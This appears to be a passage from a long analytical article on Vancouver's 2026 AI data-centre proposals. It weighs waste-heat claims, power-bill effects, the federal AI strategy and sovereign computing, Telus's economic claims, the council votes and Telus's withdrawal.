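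In November Alberta proposed keeping data centres at least 600 metres from homes, with exceptions for some projects already under way (Friesen, 2026, *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go*). The rule might help people like Kayla Piccinin, who lives 130 metres from the Olds site, but it would not reduce emissions.

If someone is going to build 150 MW of AI computing in western Canada anyway, B.C. is a far better place for it than Alberta. This argument is weaker against protesters who do not want anyone to build it.

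### Could waste heat replace gas?

Supporters of the Vancouver projects reply that the computers would heat nearby buildings, replacing gas that the downtown network burns today. "It's a net positive effect on the environment," Kieran McConnell of Creative Energy told Phan Nay. But Westbank owns part of Creative Energy, so McConnell is not a neutral judge, and he acknowledged that the network might not always be able to take all the heat.

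M3 would normally give off more heat than the city's Neighbourhood Energy Utility needs. The utility supplied 63 GWh of heat last year, an average of about 7 MW, while M3 would give off up to 26 MW. Sewage already provides most of the network's heat, and about 30 per cent comes from non-renewable sources, mainly gas boilers. M3 could therefore replace at most about 19 GWh of heat from gas, less than a tenth of the heat it would produce in a year at full power.

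That would save around 4,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. If gas plants elsewhere supplied even a twentieth of M3's electricity, they would emit more than that. The city expects the data centre's heat to help the network expand, and the saving would grow if more buildings with gas boilers joined.

Creative Energy's network is larger and depends more on gas, so West Georgia could save more gas there. But the liquid leaving the chips would be too cool to make steam. Creative Energy could use it to preheat the water for its boilers, convert part of the network to hot water, or install heat pumps, which need electricity.

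The heat would also be least reliable in cold weather, when people need it most. Any power Telus won through the competition would come with the condition that BC Hydro could cut it at 24 hours' notice, and BC Hydro would most likely do so during a cold spell. If the computers slowed down, they would produce less heat, so the networks would have to keep their gas boilers ready.

### Would household bills go up?

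Asked whether the data centres would affect people's power bills, Rieder told Phan Nay that "the short answer is no." She said BC Hydro would limit the power available to data centres, favour projects with the most benefit to B.C., and charge new data centres a premium. But Telus's first 85 MW was exempt from the competition for power and from the premium, so the main safeguards would protect households only from the effects of any expansion beyond that.

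According to BC Hydro's accounts, large industrial customers paid an average of 6.8 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025/26, while imported power cost the utility about 5.1 cents. As a rough estimate, BC Hydro would earn about $13 million a year, before delivery costs, by selling Telus 85 MW of imported power at those prices. In the drought year of 2023/24, however, imports cost about 9.7 cents. At that price, BC Hydro would lose about $22 million a year, or roughly $4 for an average household if all customers shared the loss in proportion to their bills. If Telus paid the average commercial rate of 11 cents instead, BC Hydro would not lose money even at the drought-year import price.

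Rieder's answer is therefore close to right for this project alone, but less convincing for growth in demand as a whole. BC Hydro's rates rose by 3.75 per cent in 2025 and again in 2026, partly to pay for a ten-year, $36 billion construction plan. Its annual depreciation charge rose by $154 million in 2025/26, mainly because Site C had come into service. Each large customer adds to the need for such projects, and households help pay for them. BC Hydro can also spread the cost of a dry year over later bills, so customers may not connect those bills with the dry year.

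Albertans have received a more confusing message from Premier Danielle Smith, who insisted that Meta's data centre would not raise electricity prices but advised worried people to "lock in a price" before it connected (MacPherson, 2026, *Smith Tells Albertans to ‘Lock In’ Power Prices*). Alberta has a competitive power market, where a large new buyer can push prices up quickly. In B.C., a regulator sets rates based on BC Hydro's costs, which better protects households from sudden increases.

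In comments to Vancity Lookout, COPE councillor Sean Orr asked who would pay for upgrades to the grid. The rules for sharing those costs with customers who connect directly to high-voltage lines date from 1991, and BC Hydro was preparing to ask the regulator to update them in 2026. Orr also worried that new technology could quickly make the data centres obsolete. If one closed early, other customers could be left paying for lines and substations that BC Hydro had built to serve it, unless its contract made the operator cover the cost.

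## What is the case for catching up in AI?

The federal government argues that Canadians will come to depend on AI in any case, so Canada should control some of the computers it runs on. That is a good reason to build AI data centres somewhere in Canada, but a weaker one to build them in Vancouver. The promised $9 billion was Telus's own figure, the data centres would create few permanent jobs, and nobody had guaranteed residents a share of the returns.

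### The government's argument

*Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the Government of Canada published in 2026 under the slogan "AI for All", makes the argument most fully. It starts from the fact that Canadian researchers helped invent modern AI but Canadian businesses have been slow to use it. Only 12 per cent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Among small and medium-sized businesses, the figure was about 8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent in France and 26 per cent in Germany. The government wants 60 per cent of all businesses to use AI by 2034, and it expects this to create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031.

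The other argument is about control. Canadian companies train their models and keep sensitive data on systems that foreign companies own, which the strategy calls "a strategic exposure Canada cannot afford to leave in place".

Solomon, the AI minister, has mostly talked about competition. At the May announcement with Telus, he acknowledged that investing in the B.C. data centres was risky but said Canada had to take such risks to stay competitive, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Telus and feds announce AI data cluster in B.C* (2026). Taleeb Noormohamed, his parliamentary secretary and the MP for Vancouver Granville, answered the protesters in June. "We need this compute power in this country," he told Phan Nay, so that businesses could grow and researchers could protect their intellectual property. He also said that "data centres are getting built".

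The strategy includes a $500 million Canadian Tech Growth Fund, which will invest in promising AI companies and sometimes take part ownership. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Toronto AI company Cohere, said it would help start-ups stay in Canada, according to CFA's *Ottawa's AI strategy includes more than $2.3-billion for training, adoption and startups*. The fund is for companies that make AI, not for data centres. MobileSyrup's *Federal government announces $500 million round of AI funding* (2026) reported that Solomon had announced $500 million for AI investment on 15 October. That may have been the same fund, but the strategy has two other AI programmes of the same size.

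News reports said the strategy committed to supporting at least 850 MW of data centres by 2030. The strategy itself is more tentative, saying that partnerships with the private sector "are being finalized" and "have proposed" 850 MW, which could later grow to 2,300 MW. If the 850 MW included Telus's three B.C. sites, they made up more than a sixth of it.

In November the federal budget also promised to help Canadian AI companies get access to 500 MW of computing. It is unclear whether this is part of the 850 MW. In December 2024 the previous government committed $15 billion in financing for data centres, but that programme never launched, according to The Logic.

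### How far behind is Canada?

The United States had 40.6 gigawatts of data centre capacity in early 2026, and Canada had 1.4 gigawatts in September 2025, according to BLG (2026). The US figure is 29 times Canada's, but the US has about eight times as many people, so it has about three and a half times as much capacity per person. These figures cover all data centres, including those that only store files or run websites.

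Canada has about 300 MW of data-centre capacity for AI, according to a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) estimate reported in BetaKit's *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government’s 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (2026). BCG's *Data Centres Are the New Critical Infrastructure* put the world's capacity for generative AI at 19,000 MW in 2025, excluding China. Canada's share would then be about 1.6 per cent, while its economy is a little over 2 per cent of the world's outside China. Canada is behind, but by much less than a comparison with the US suggests.

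The gap could widen quickly because other countries are building too. BCG expects demand to reach 119 gigawatts by 2030. Canada would need about 1.9 gigawatts to keep its present share, and 850 megawatts would be 0.7 per cent of that demand.

Companies also plan to build data centres in Canada beyond the 850 MW. The strategy cites an estimate that commercial users will need 5.5 gigawatts by 2030. According to the strategy, hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, are expected to supply much of it. Meta's one-gigawatt data centre in Alberta alone would have more than three times Canada's current AI capacity. Canada may therefore catch up in the number of computers it hosts, but hardly in the number it controls.

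There is some evidence of a shortage of AI data-centre capacity now. Telus said that its first AI data centre, in Rimouski, Quebec, had sold out. Ali Asaria of Transformer Lab, a start-up, told BetaKit that "almost nobody has capacity available at any price." Developers need large, long-term commitments from customers before lenders will finance a building. They can get these from a foreign company with a strong credit rating, so they have little reason to wait for a Canadian start-up that may not exist in three years.

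The need for much more capacity is harder to establish. Sean Mullin, who helped design Ottawa's earlier computing strategy, told BetaKit that 500 MW "would be quite a lot right now" but might be a small share of demand by 2028 or 2029. He also noted that builders were assuming a huge increase in demand. BCG's forecast depends on a similar assumption, and consultancies like BCG sell advice to the companies that would build the data centres.

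The strategy itself partly supports the sceptics' argument. It says that "low literacy and low trust are the binding constraints" on the use of AI in Canada, which came 44th of 47 countries in a study of AI training and literacy. A company that doesn't trust AI, or doesn't know what to do with it, will not start using it because a data centre has opened nearby. *Vancouver's AI Data Centre Divide Deepens* (Dellplain, 2026) also reported that most Canadians opposed government support for building data centres in a national poll in August.

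### What "sovereign" computing protects

Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can order a company within their jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is in Canada. A hospital that rents space in an American company's data centre in Toronto gets faster service than it would from one in Virginia, but its data would still not be fully protected from American courts. GoGeomatics' *Beyond Residency* therefore calls for data centres and cloud platforms that Canadians own.

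Ottawa makes the same distinction in its Compute Access Fund, which helps Canadian companies rent computing power. According to *Canada Pours Another $700 Million Into AI Compute* (Faisal, 2026), the fund will cover up to 80 per cent of the cost if the provider is Canadian-owned, operated and governed, and up to 50 per cent for other eligible providers based in Canada.

Telus would have qualified as Canadian under most definitions. Its customers would have had good, though perhaps not complete, protection against foreign orders to hand over their data, because Telus also does business in the US. They would also have been less likely to lose service suddenly. If Washington told American cloud companies to stop serving Canada, those companies' Canadian customers could lose access the same day, while Telus's computers in Vancouver would keep running.

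Telus planned to fill the data centres with chips from Nvidia, an American company that has most of them made in Taiwan, and to use Nvidia's software and networking equipment as well. If the US blocked exports to Canada, Telus could keep using the chips it already had, but could not replace them as they failed or became outdated. Canadian ownership would turn an immediate crisis into a slower one, which would help by giving the government time to negotiate or find another supplier.

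Foreign AI models create a similar weakness. A Canadian company can run its own model, or one released for anyone to download, without asking permission. But the developer of a closed American model can withdraw the company's access, even if the model runs on chips in Canada. The strategy calls for supporting Canadian models for this reason and names Cohere as the main commercial example.

Some critics think Ottawa is focusing on the wrong part of the problem. GoGeomatics' *The Sovereign Illusion* argues that buying hardware doesn't settle who governs the data systems that run on it. Osborne (2026), in *Did the budget forget the internet… again?*, found that the November budget had plenty of big infrastructure but little digital policy. The budget did include $1 billion for government IT projects, which Osborne thought would help if Canadian providers built them. This objection is strong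 because a new data centre in Mount Pleasant does little for the independence of a government department that keeps its email, documents and payroll in American software.

Ajay Agrawal, a University of Toronto professor on Ottawa's AI task force, suggested that Canada gain leverage by becoming a major producer of something other countries need for AI. His examples were power, critical minerals and advanced semiconductor packaging, according to The Logic. The proposal assumes that Canada will never make everything itself, but other countries would have more to lose by cutting it off. It could also mean more mines and power plants.

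The protesters were right that the push to catch up in AI involves resource extraction. The national strategy names energy and natural resources as one of its five priority sectors, and calls for companies to use AI to "optimize extraction". BCG thinks gas plants with carbon capture are the best way to power data centres at scale, and sees this as an opportunity for Canada.

### Where does the $9 billion come from?

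Telus did not say who produced its estimate of $9 billion in "economic value" for B.C., how they calculated it or what period it covers. Its chief executive at the time, Darren Entwistle, described the same sum as an injection "into the Canadian economy", and BetaKit reported it as potential "economic activity".

These phrases can mean different things. Economic activity often means total spending, including money that goes straight abroad. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only the value that people and companies in a place add, so an imported chip adds nothing to it. Economic impact studies usually start with a project's spending, then add the business it creates for suppliers and the money workers spend in local shops. Many do not subtract what the same workers, land and electricity would have produced otherwise.

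Telus has not published its calculation of the $9 billion, but most of it could be the cost of the project. Bell has announced a $50 billion buildout for its planned 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Saskatchewan. At the same cost per megawatt, a 150 MW project would cost about $6 billion. Chips and servers usually account for more than half the cost of an AI data centre, and Telus was going to buy its chips from Nvidia. If Telus counted these costs in its figure, B.C. would have kept far less than $9 billion.

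Even if the sum is accurate, it looks smaller as an annual figure. If it covers the six years to 2032, it comes to $1.5 billion a year, in a province with an annual economic output of more than $400 billion.

The federal strategy forecasts a larger gain, a 3 per cent increase in GDP "representing nearly $200 billion", but its forecast isn't much clearer. Canada's GDP is a little over $3 trillion a year, so 3 per cent would be about $100 billion. The two figures are consistent only if the $200 billion is a total over more than one year.

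Whatever their size, these gains would come mainly from using AI rather than hosting it. A dental office in Surrey that lets a chatbot book its appointments saves the same amount of time whether the model runs in Vancouver or Oregon. The 250,000 jobs in the strategy would also come from adoption. Forecasts like these support training people and helping businesses use AI, but they are little help in deciding whether to build a data centre at a particular address.

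### Jobs and taxes

The construction jobs in Telus's forecast would be real and often well paid, but temporary, and building a laboratory or a factory on the same land would also create construction jobs.

The permanent jobs would include electricians, cooling technicians, network engineers and security guards. If the "hundreds" of jobs that Telus promised across its three sites meant 300, there would be one for every 2,400 square feet of floor. The table compares that ratio with common planning assumptions for other uses of a 100,000-square-foot building, roughly the size of M3.

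| Use of the building | Square feet per worker | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | 200 | 500 |
| Light manufacturing | 500 | 200 |
| Warehouse | 1,000 | 100 |
| AI data centre, if Telus meant 300 jobs in all | 2,400 | 42 |

These numbers are rough, but even if Telus meant 600 jobs, a data centre of this size would employ fewer people than a warehouse. City councillor Lucy Maloney was probably right when she told council in November that data centres "create fewer jobs than other industrial uses of the land" (Jäger, 2026, *Vancouver city council votes unanimously to 'address the risks'*).

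Supporters can answer that the important jobs are at the companies that rent the computers. Some of these may be in Vancouver, and may do better with a reliable supply of computing. But they would not need to be in the same city, or even the same province, as the chips, so Vancouver can't count on those jobs in return for giving up the land.

Tax revenue is a better argument. *Canada's Blind Spot*, a case for data centres by the consultancy StrategyCorp, points out that investment and property tax revenue go to the place where a data centre is built. A data centre that replaced a half-empty office block would probably be worth more and so pay more tax. But B.C. generally taxes land and buildings, not movable equipment such as servers, so most of the money spent on an AI data centre would not increase its property tax.

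The province would probably collect more tax than the city. Its 7 per cent sales tax would normally apply to the servers, bringing in $70 million for every billion dollars spent on them. Corporate income tax might take longer to come in, because the federal government lets companies write off some investments quickly. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much tax either Vancouver building would generate.

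### Would researchers get access?

Telus listed researchers, start-ups and public institutions among its intended customers. It did not say it would reserve any computing capacity for them or charge them less, so they would have had to compete with other customers for it.

Ottawa is offering $890 million to whoever builds a public supercomputer for researchers, according to Hemmadi (2026). The money covers design, construction and operation over seven years, and companies can take part only as partners in a consortium, as Torys (2026) explained. The Compute Access Fund, which Solomon increased from $300 million to $1 billion on 26 November, supports smaller companies' projects that cost between $100,000 and $5 million.

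Both programmes weaken the case for any particular private data centre. A biologist at the University of British Columbia could use a public supercomputer in another province, and a Vancouver start-up could spend its subsidy with a provider in Quebec. Noormohamed was right that researchers need computing power, and probably right that some of it should be in Canada, but that doesn't mean it has to be in downtown Vancouver.

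### Who would make the profit?

James Choi, who marched in May, told The North Star that "billionaires only want to progress profit rather than people." The Vancouver projects were commercial. Westbank and its property partners would have provided the buildings, and Telus would have owned the computers and rented them out. Telus is a public company whose shareholders include pension funds and many small investors, so the profits would not all have gone to billionaires. But residents would have had no claim on the profits unless they owned shares.

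Profits were not certain either. Entwistle planned to buy the chips outright for some of Telus's data centres. Analysts told Galea and Castaldo that this was expensive and left Telus with the risk that the chips would soon be out of date. Since Telus withdrew, Westbank has told BetaKit that its new partners are Canadian and "will meet sovereignty requirements". It has not named them, so the public can't check who owns them or what those requirements are.

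The customers might not have been Canadian. ISED, the federal department behind the sovereign data centre programme, wanted projects "designed to serve a broad spectrum of Canadian clients", which doesn't rule out foreign ones. Telus emphasised Canadian demand in a press release that also promoted Vancouver as a "digital gateway to Asia-Pacific markets". Ottawa and Telus never settled the terms of their memorandum, so there was no known limit on how much computing capacity Telus could have sold abroad.

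Foreign customers would not necessarily be bad for Vancouver, since they would pay the same rent and exports bring money into the country. But a government that justifies a data centre by saying Canadians lack computing power should make sure that Canadians can use it.

In its budget, the federal government tries to deal with this through offtake agreements and backstops. In an offtake agreement, a buyer promises to buy a set amount of a product. For example, Ottawa might promise to rent part of a data centre for five years and pass the computing on to a group of start-ups. The developer could then show its bank that it has a reliable customer. A backstop is a guarantee that the government will pay if the start-ups don't.

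Both could help small companies get computing they could not otherwise book, but they would also move risk from investors to taxpayers. If demand is strong, the owners keep the profit and the guarantee costs nothing, but if demand collapses, the public pays for chips that nobody wants. Ottawa could ask for a stake in return, as it plans to do with some companies in the Tech Growth Fund. Without a stake or similar return, the protesters' complaint about profit would be a strong one, though it did not yet apply to the Vancouver projects, which had no announced federal money.

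Residents would have received some tax revenue, a few dozen jobs at M3 and more at West Georgia, and waste heat. Entwistle said the heat would lower energy costs, but Telus did not promise anyone a lower price. In July Maloney asked council to look into larger community amenity contributions, which are payments or facilities that developers provide when the city rezones their land. Dellplain reported that the majority voted her motion down. Ottawa released its principles for data centres in September, almost four months after Telus began promoting its plan. The principles call on developers to show local benefits, according to Kervin (2026) in *Canada sets framework for responsible data centre development*.

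### Krüg's two tests

Kris Krüg had wanted the public to have a chance to bargain over the projects, and in November he gave council his terms. He proposed judging each new data centre by whether the harm is acceptable and whether the public shares in the returns. Jäger quotes him as wanting "wealth built on our grid and our land" to flow back to residents.

Krüg accepts that people will keep using AI. He told council that they will need somewhere to get their "tokens", the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies charge for. Today most of the computing for this comes from elsewhere, "on someone else's terms". He wants the city to invest in local AI computing that is "clean, green, just", and does not think Vancouver has to copy Silicon Valley's hyperscalers or the newer companies that rent out GPUs.

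This is more useful than a general argument about whether AI is good, because it gives council something to negotiate. The Telus plan would probably have failed the second test, because Telus had forecast economic gains but offered no public share of the revenue and no computing reserved for local users. The plan could have passed with fairly modest changes, such as a fixed annual payment to the city or a block of computing time for universities and start-ups at cost.

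Krüg's idea that the city should invest is riskier. Maloney said in the summer that Vancouver was working with a "really tight budget", and councillors have no special skill in predicting how much people will pay for computing in 2031. The city already owns infrastructure, including its district heating network, but a GPU may be out of date in five years, while pipes can last for decades.

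## What changed after the protests?

By early December 2026 Vancouver had a new mayor and council, Telus had left both projects, and city staff had orders to write rules for AI data centres. But Westbank still planned to build, and council had not imposed a moratorium. The protests probably helped drive Telus away. The election made the new rules possible, but there is much less evidence that the protests decided it.

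### Three votes in July

Lucy Maloney, a councillor from the small progressive party OneCity, was the first to try to slow the projects down. In *Addressing the Risks of Digital Infrastructure*, Maloney (2026) asked council to have staff report on how to require impact assessments, on a business licence that made operators publish their water use, power use and noise levels every year, and on larger payments from developers. Council would not schedule a decision on M3 until it had those reports. For West Georgia, staff would look for ways to apply the new rules before the city issued permits. Daily Hive's *Vancouver councillor wants to pump the brakes on AI data centres* described the proposal as a pause on large new data centres until the city had a way to assess their risks, but other developers could have kept applying under it.

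Maloney also wanted staff to study noise complaints around 175 West Cordova Street, a downtown building she cited as an example of an AI data centre conversion already moving forward.

Council debated the motion on 15 July, a day after scheduling the M3 hearing for 23 July. All 21 members of the public who spoke supported the motion. Mayor Ken Sim and six councillors from his party, ABC, defeated it by seven votes to three, according to the City of Vancouver's *Report to Council* (2026). Maloney, Sean Orr of COPE and Rebecca Bligh voted in favour. Pete Fry, the Green councillor who would become mayor three months later, was absent.

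The same afternoon, council approved a motion from ABC's Mike Klassen to look into an "innovation hub" where start-ups, investors and researchers could work together. Maloney and Orr voted against it. In *A Tale of Two Cities*, Dellplain saw the two motions as evidence of a deepening split over technology. But a person could easily support both, because a hub would bring technology workers into the city and an AI data centre would bring very few.

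Six days after rejecting Maloney's motion, the ABC councillors agreed to a delay. One of them, Lisa Dominato, brought an urgent motion to reschedule the M3 hearing, Daily Hive reported. Council decided to start by cancelling its earlier decision to hold the hearing. The vote was unanimous, though Sim was on leave that day. This left M3 to the next council, but without any of the assessments Maloney had asked for.

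The best-documented explanation for the delay is a lack of time. On 14 July council added several meeting days, including a Saturday, because of an "extraordinarily high number of agenda items", according to the City of Vancouver's *Council Meeting Minutes* (2026). Other July business was also delayed until after the election because council and staff ran short of time before the August break. M3 had already drawn 579 public submissions, so a hearing on it could have taken several evenings.

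A full calendar can't be the whole explanation, because council already knew about it when it chose 23 July. The election probably mattered too. Approving M3 would have angered its opponents three months before the election, and refusing it would have disappointed Telus and the federal government. The marches and submissions had helped make the decision awkward, and postponing it avoided both outcomes.

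### The October election

On 17 October voters elected Fry as mayor and a council dominated by Greens and COPE, according to *The Greening of Vancouver City Hall* (Hyslop, St. Denis and colleagues, 2026). Only three of the ten councillors, Maloney, Orr and Klassen, had served on the previous council. The table combines the July vote with the election results from *Vancouverites elect almost entirely new slate of city councillors* (Jäger, 2026). It includes the mayor, who has one vote, like each councillor.

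| Party | Seats in July | Vote on Maloney's July motion | Seats after the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 7 | Against | 1 |
| Greens | 1 | Absent | 5 |
| COPE | 1 | For | 4 |
| OneCity | 1 | For | 1 |
| Other (Rebecca Bligh) | 1 | For | 0 |

Klassen was the only one of the seven opponents still on council. Solomon Yi-Kieran, one of COPE's new members, had spoken at the first march in May as a candidate and was now the city's youngest-ever councillor.

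COPE had campaigned for a moratorium, but it holds four of the 11 votes and needs at least two more from other parties to pass one. Fry had promised to be a moderate leader.

### What the November motion requires

The new council took office on 2 November and debated its first members' motions on 18 November. The 11 motions included a new version of Maloney's, according to Daily Hive's *Vancouver City Council's first 11 motions signal a strong change in direction* (2026). The sponsor of a separate motion on the responsible use of AI at city hall withdrew it from the agenda, and it is unclear whether it will return.

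Maloney's motion passed unanimously, so Klassen supported it after opposing the July version. In July staff would have reported on how to develop an impact requirement. This time council told them to "urgently develop" one, as Jäger reported. A company that wanted to build a data centre would have to commission a third-party assessment before the city rezoned the land or issued permits. The assessment would cover:

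- water use
- greenhouse gas emissions and other possible air pollutants
- noise and heat, and what the developer would do about them, including heat recovery
- jobs, compared with other industrial uses that would be viable on the same land

This would fill some of the gaps in what the public knew about M3. Someone outside Telus and Westbank would have to check the water figures, and residents would learn before council voted on a rezoning how loud the fans might be. The job comparison would probably count against an AI data centre, since even a warehouse may employ more people.

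Staff have yet to settle details that will affect how useful the assessments are. The developer would choose and pay the assessor, which is common for studies of this kind but gives the assessor a reason to please the developer. The city could reduce this problem by approving the choice of firm or having its own engineers check the work. Staff must also decide which emissions to count. A study that covered only the building would include emissions from its backup generators but not from gas-burning power plants outside B.C. that might supply it in a dry year.

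The assessment would not cover privacy, copyright, the effects of AI on employment elsewhere, or mining on Indigenous lands, which were among the protesters' main objections. Leaving them out may be sensible, since a city has little power over most of them, but people who marched because they oppose AI itself got very little from the motion.

Yi-Kieran added an amendment asking staff to define AI data centres separately from other "bulk data storage", the zoning term that had confused residents in the spring. Without a separate definition, the owner of a small server room might need the same study as the developer of a 40 MW building. Staff could copy BC Hydro's test, which depends on the share of electricity used for AI, but a threshold in megawatts would be easier to check and more closely related to the noise and heat that bother neighbours. The share used for AI can change from month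 to month as customers run different work, and a large building full of ordinary servers can be just as loud and hot as an AI data centre.

The motion did not bind any existing application when it passed, because the requirement did not exist yet. It is unclear whether the finished requirement will cover M3, since Westbank applied for that rezoning in September 2025. It is more likely to cover West Georgia, because the ten-storey building still needs its own application.

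However, council can ask for the same information about M3 without a new rule, because owners have no right to a rezoning. Council could refuse to hold a hearing until Westbank provides an assessment, or hold the hearing and vote no.

Westbank's application stays open and staff can keep working on it, so the motion is not a moratorium. The motion also sets no limits on noise, heat or emissions, so council could approve or reject a data centre regardless of its assessment results. The motion could still become a pause in practice if staff took a year to write the assessment requirement and council approved nothing until they finished.

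### Hamilton and Calgary

The city council in Hamilton, Ontario, considered an interim control by-law to pause AI data centres on the same day that Vancouver's council rejected Maloney's first motion. Ontario law lets a municipality use such a by-law to freeze a particular use of land for up to a year, extendable to two years in total, while it studies what permanent rules it needs. The Public Record's *Live coverage Hamilton City Council votes today on AI data centre bylaw* (2026) reported 305 written submissions, and 50 to 75 opponents in the public gallery that morning. The outcome of the vote is unconfirmed.

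An interim control by-law takes effect as soon as council passes it, so developers can't rush to get approval before the rules change. But it also stops projects that would meet any reasonable standard. Vancouver's motion doesn't stop those projects, but it leaves a period in which a project could go ahead under the old rules.

Calgary's council voted 13 to 2 on 17 November, the day before Vancouver's vote, to explore new powers over large data centres. Staff will investigate changes to the city's land use by-law that would let council temporarily stop applications in new or fast-growing industries. According to Calgary Dispatch's *Calgary council votes 13–2 to pursue data-centre rules, stops short of moratorium* (2026), the vote did not stop any applications or decide on a large data centre already under review in the city's northeast. Calgary, like Vancouver, had not resolved how new rules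 would treat existing applications.

The Vancouver and Calgary councils both assigned work to their staff and did not intervene in current projects. Calgary is considering a power to halt applications, while Vancouver is considering a requirement to study their effects. Calgary's approach could turn out to be stricter, even though Vancouver's politicians were more closely involved with the protests.

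Some governments had gone further or chosen other methods. CTV News' *Council debates AI data centres within Vancouver* (2026) noted that New York already had a moratorium when Vancouver's council debated the issue in July. In August, Ontario's government introduced a "playbook" that favours AI data centres whose owners pay the full cost of their electricity and limit harm to their neighbours, according to Dellplain.

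### Why did Telus leave?

Telus and Westbank confirmed on 13 November, in response to a reporter's questions, that Telus was no longer involved in either Vancouver project. Daily Hive published the news the next day in *Telus no longer a partner*, four days before the council vote. A Telus spokesperson said the company had "decided not to proceed" but did not explain why. Westbank said it was going ahead with a new partnership.

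An unnamed source told Galea and Castaldo that a lack of local support had made Telus reconsider. The source said the opposition would have made it hard to proceed, but that Telus was still open to opportunities at the two sites. This account is the most direct evidence that the protests had an effect, and it is consistent with the timing. By November, M3 could no longer open before the end of the year, and Telus faced a council with only one ABC member.

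But the source is anonymous, and "local support" could refer to the new council as much as to the marchers. A company with money troubles might also prefer to blame its decision on angry neighbours.

Telus was carrying heavy debt, and its share price had fallen by nearly 25 per cent since the start of the year, according to BetaKit. Darren Entwistle, the chief executive who had announced the data centres, retired at the end of June. His successor, Victor Dodig, began selling assets and cut the dividend. In September Dodig told investors that Telus would become smaller and concentrate on telecommunications and data centres (Blake, 2026, *Telus Wants to Shrink Itself and Bet Big on Data Centres*).

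Under Entwistle, Telus planned to fill Westbank's buildings with expensive chips. Dodig told analysts that under the new strategy, Telus could instead connect other developers' data centres to its fibre network. It was also considering building "shells", which have a secure power supply but no computers. Westbank was already providing the shells in Vancouver, so Telus would have had good reason to rethink the deal even without the protests.

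Trouble among Telus's property partners may have been another reason for its decision. Allied Properties, one of the partners at West Georgia, was looking for a new chief executive and facing falling earnings and debt related to Westbank, according to Daily Hive's *Allied REIT seeks leadership change amid $4-billion debt, Westbank loan uncertainty*. A court had also appointed a receiver to take charge of another downtown Westbank site on behalf of creditors. These problems would worry any company about to install chips in a building, but nobody has publicly linked them to Telus's decision.

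The business reasons best explain why Telus wanted to spend less on chips, and local opposition helps explain why it gave up these two sites in particular. Telus is still expanding in Kamloops and looking for partners and locations elsewhere in B.C., which it would have no reason to do if it simply wanted to get out of AI.

### The position in December

Westbank told BetaKit in mid-November that it had chosen its new partners and would announce them in the coming months. It had apparently not named them by early December. M3 still had no rezoning and no publicly known tenant, though Dellplain reported on 27 November that more public consultation was coming. West Georgia was no closer to approval.

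Power could be a new problem. Telus still needs some of its first 85 MW for Kamloops, and it is unclear whether Westbank's new partners can take over the rest on the same terms. If they can't, they may have to compete for power and pay a premium.

The federal government still wants more AI computing in Canada. A spokesperson for Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, referred questions about the withdrawal to Telus and described the memorandum with the company as a framework for exploring more capacity.

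The Conservatives, who took power in British Columbia in the autumn, do not seem to have said whether they support the two Vancouver data centres. Ravi Kahlon, who endorsed the projects in May, was a minister in the previous government. Telus said in November that it was working with the provincial government on its wider plans, which suggests that the new government is at least willing to talk about AI data centres. The government's position will matter most for West Georgia, because the province can change the rules BC Hydro uses to ration electricity for AI.

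### Did the marches cause any of this?

Some opposition on council came before the marches. By 20 May, three days before the first march, Orr had asked in *ORR Report* whether Vancouver's residents would "pick data centres" or "something else" if they could decide how to use the city's energy and space. Maloney announced her motion after two marches, but it mainly cited evidence from the United States, along with a Tyee opinion article published five days before the first march. She might well have brought the motion without the marches. But they brought the issue to many more people and probably helped to fill the list of speakers on 15 July.

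The protests did not persuade the council then in office. ABC voted against Maloney's motion less than three weeks after the second march, which was larger than the first. The October march came too late to affect the motion or the deferral, so it could have influenced only the election and what followed.

The November vote resulted directly from the election. Maloney's July motion failed because ABC had seven of the 11 votes, but her November motion could have passed without ABC's votes. It is much less certain whether the marches helped elect the new council.

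Party platforms provide some evidence that data centres did not decide the election. TEAM for a Livable Vancouver also backed a moratorium, and the Vancouver Liberals' candidate for mayor criticised the Mount Pleasant plan, but neither party won a seat. COPE's candidate for mayor, Stephanie Allen, lost to Fry. If data centres had been the deciding issue, TEAM and Allen should have done better. The issue may still have helped COPE's council candidates, since voters could choose up to ten councillors and didn't have to rank their concerns.

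A single planning dispute is unlikely to explain losses as large as ABC's, and voters had many other issues to consider. Jäger quotes Orr on election night calling the result "a repudiation of these fear and division tactics", with no mention of AI. The new council's first agenda included a tenants' rights by-law that would control rents when one tenant replaces another. Councillors also prepared, then withdrew, motions on a proposed oil pipeline and on support for hotel workers affected by the World Cup.

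Polls show that data centres were unpopular, but not that the issue changed how people voted. According to a course page on the UBC Wiki, 71 per cent of British Columbians would oppose a data centre in their neighbourhood. The page doesn't name the pollster or give the exact question, and people often object to large industrial buildings near their homes, whatever is inside. The August poll in which most Canadians opposed government support for data centres was national, so the Vancouver marches can have had little effect on the result. In the Simon Fraser University survey, the share of B.C. residents who thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits rose nine points in two years, but much of that rise probably came before the first march.

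None of these polls measured how much data centres mattered to Vancouver voters compared with rent or taxes. A survey that measured this before May and again in October would be much better evidence of what the marches achieved.

Calgary's vote also suggests that Vancouver's marchers were not the only reason for the change at city hall. Calgary's council was considering a different project and reached a similar decision within a day. People had protested in Calgary too, so this does not rule out protest as a cause, but both councils were also responding to the same rapid growth of the industry and reports of problems in the United States.
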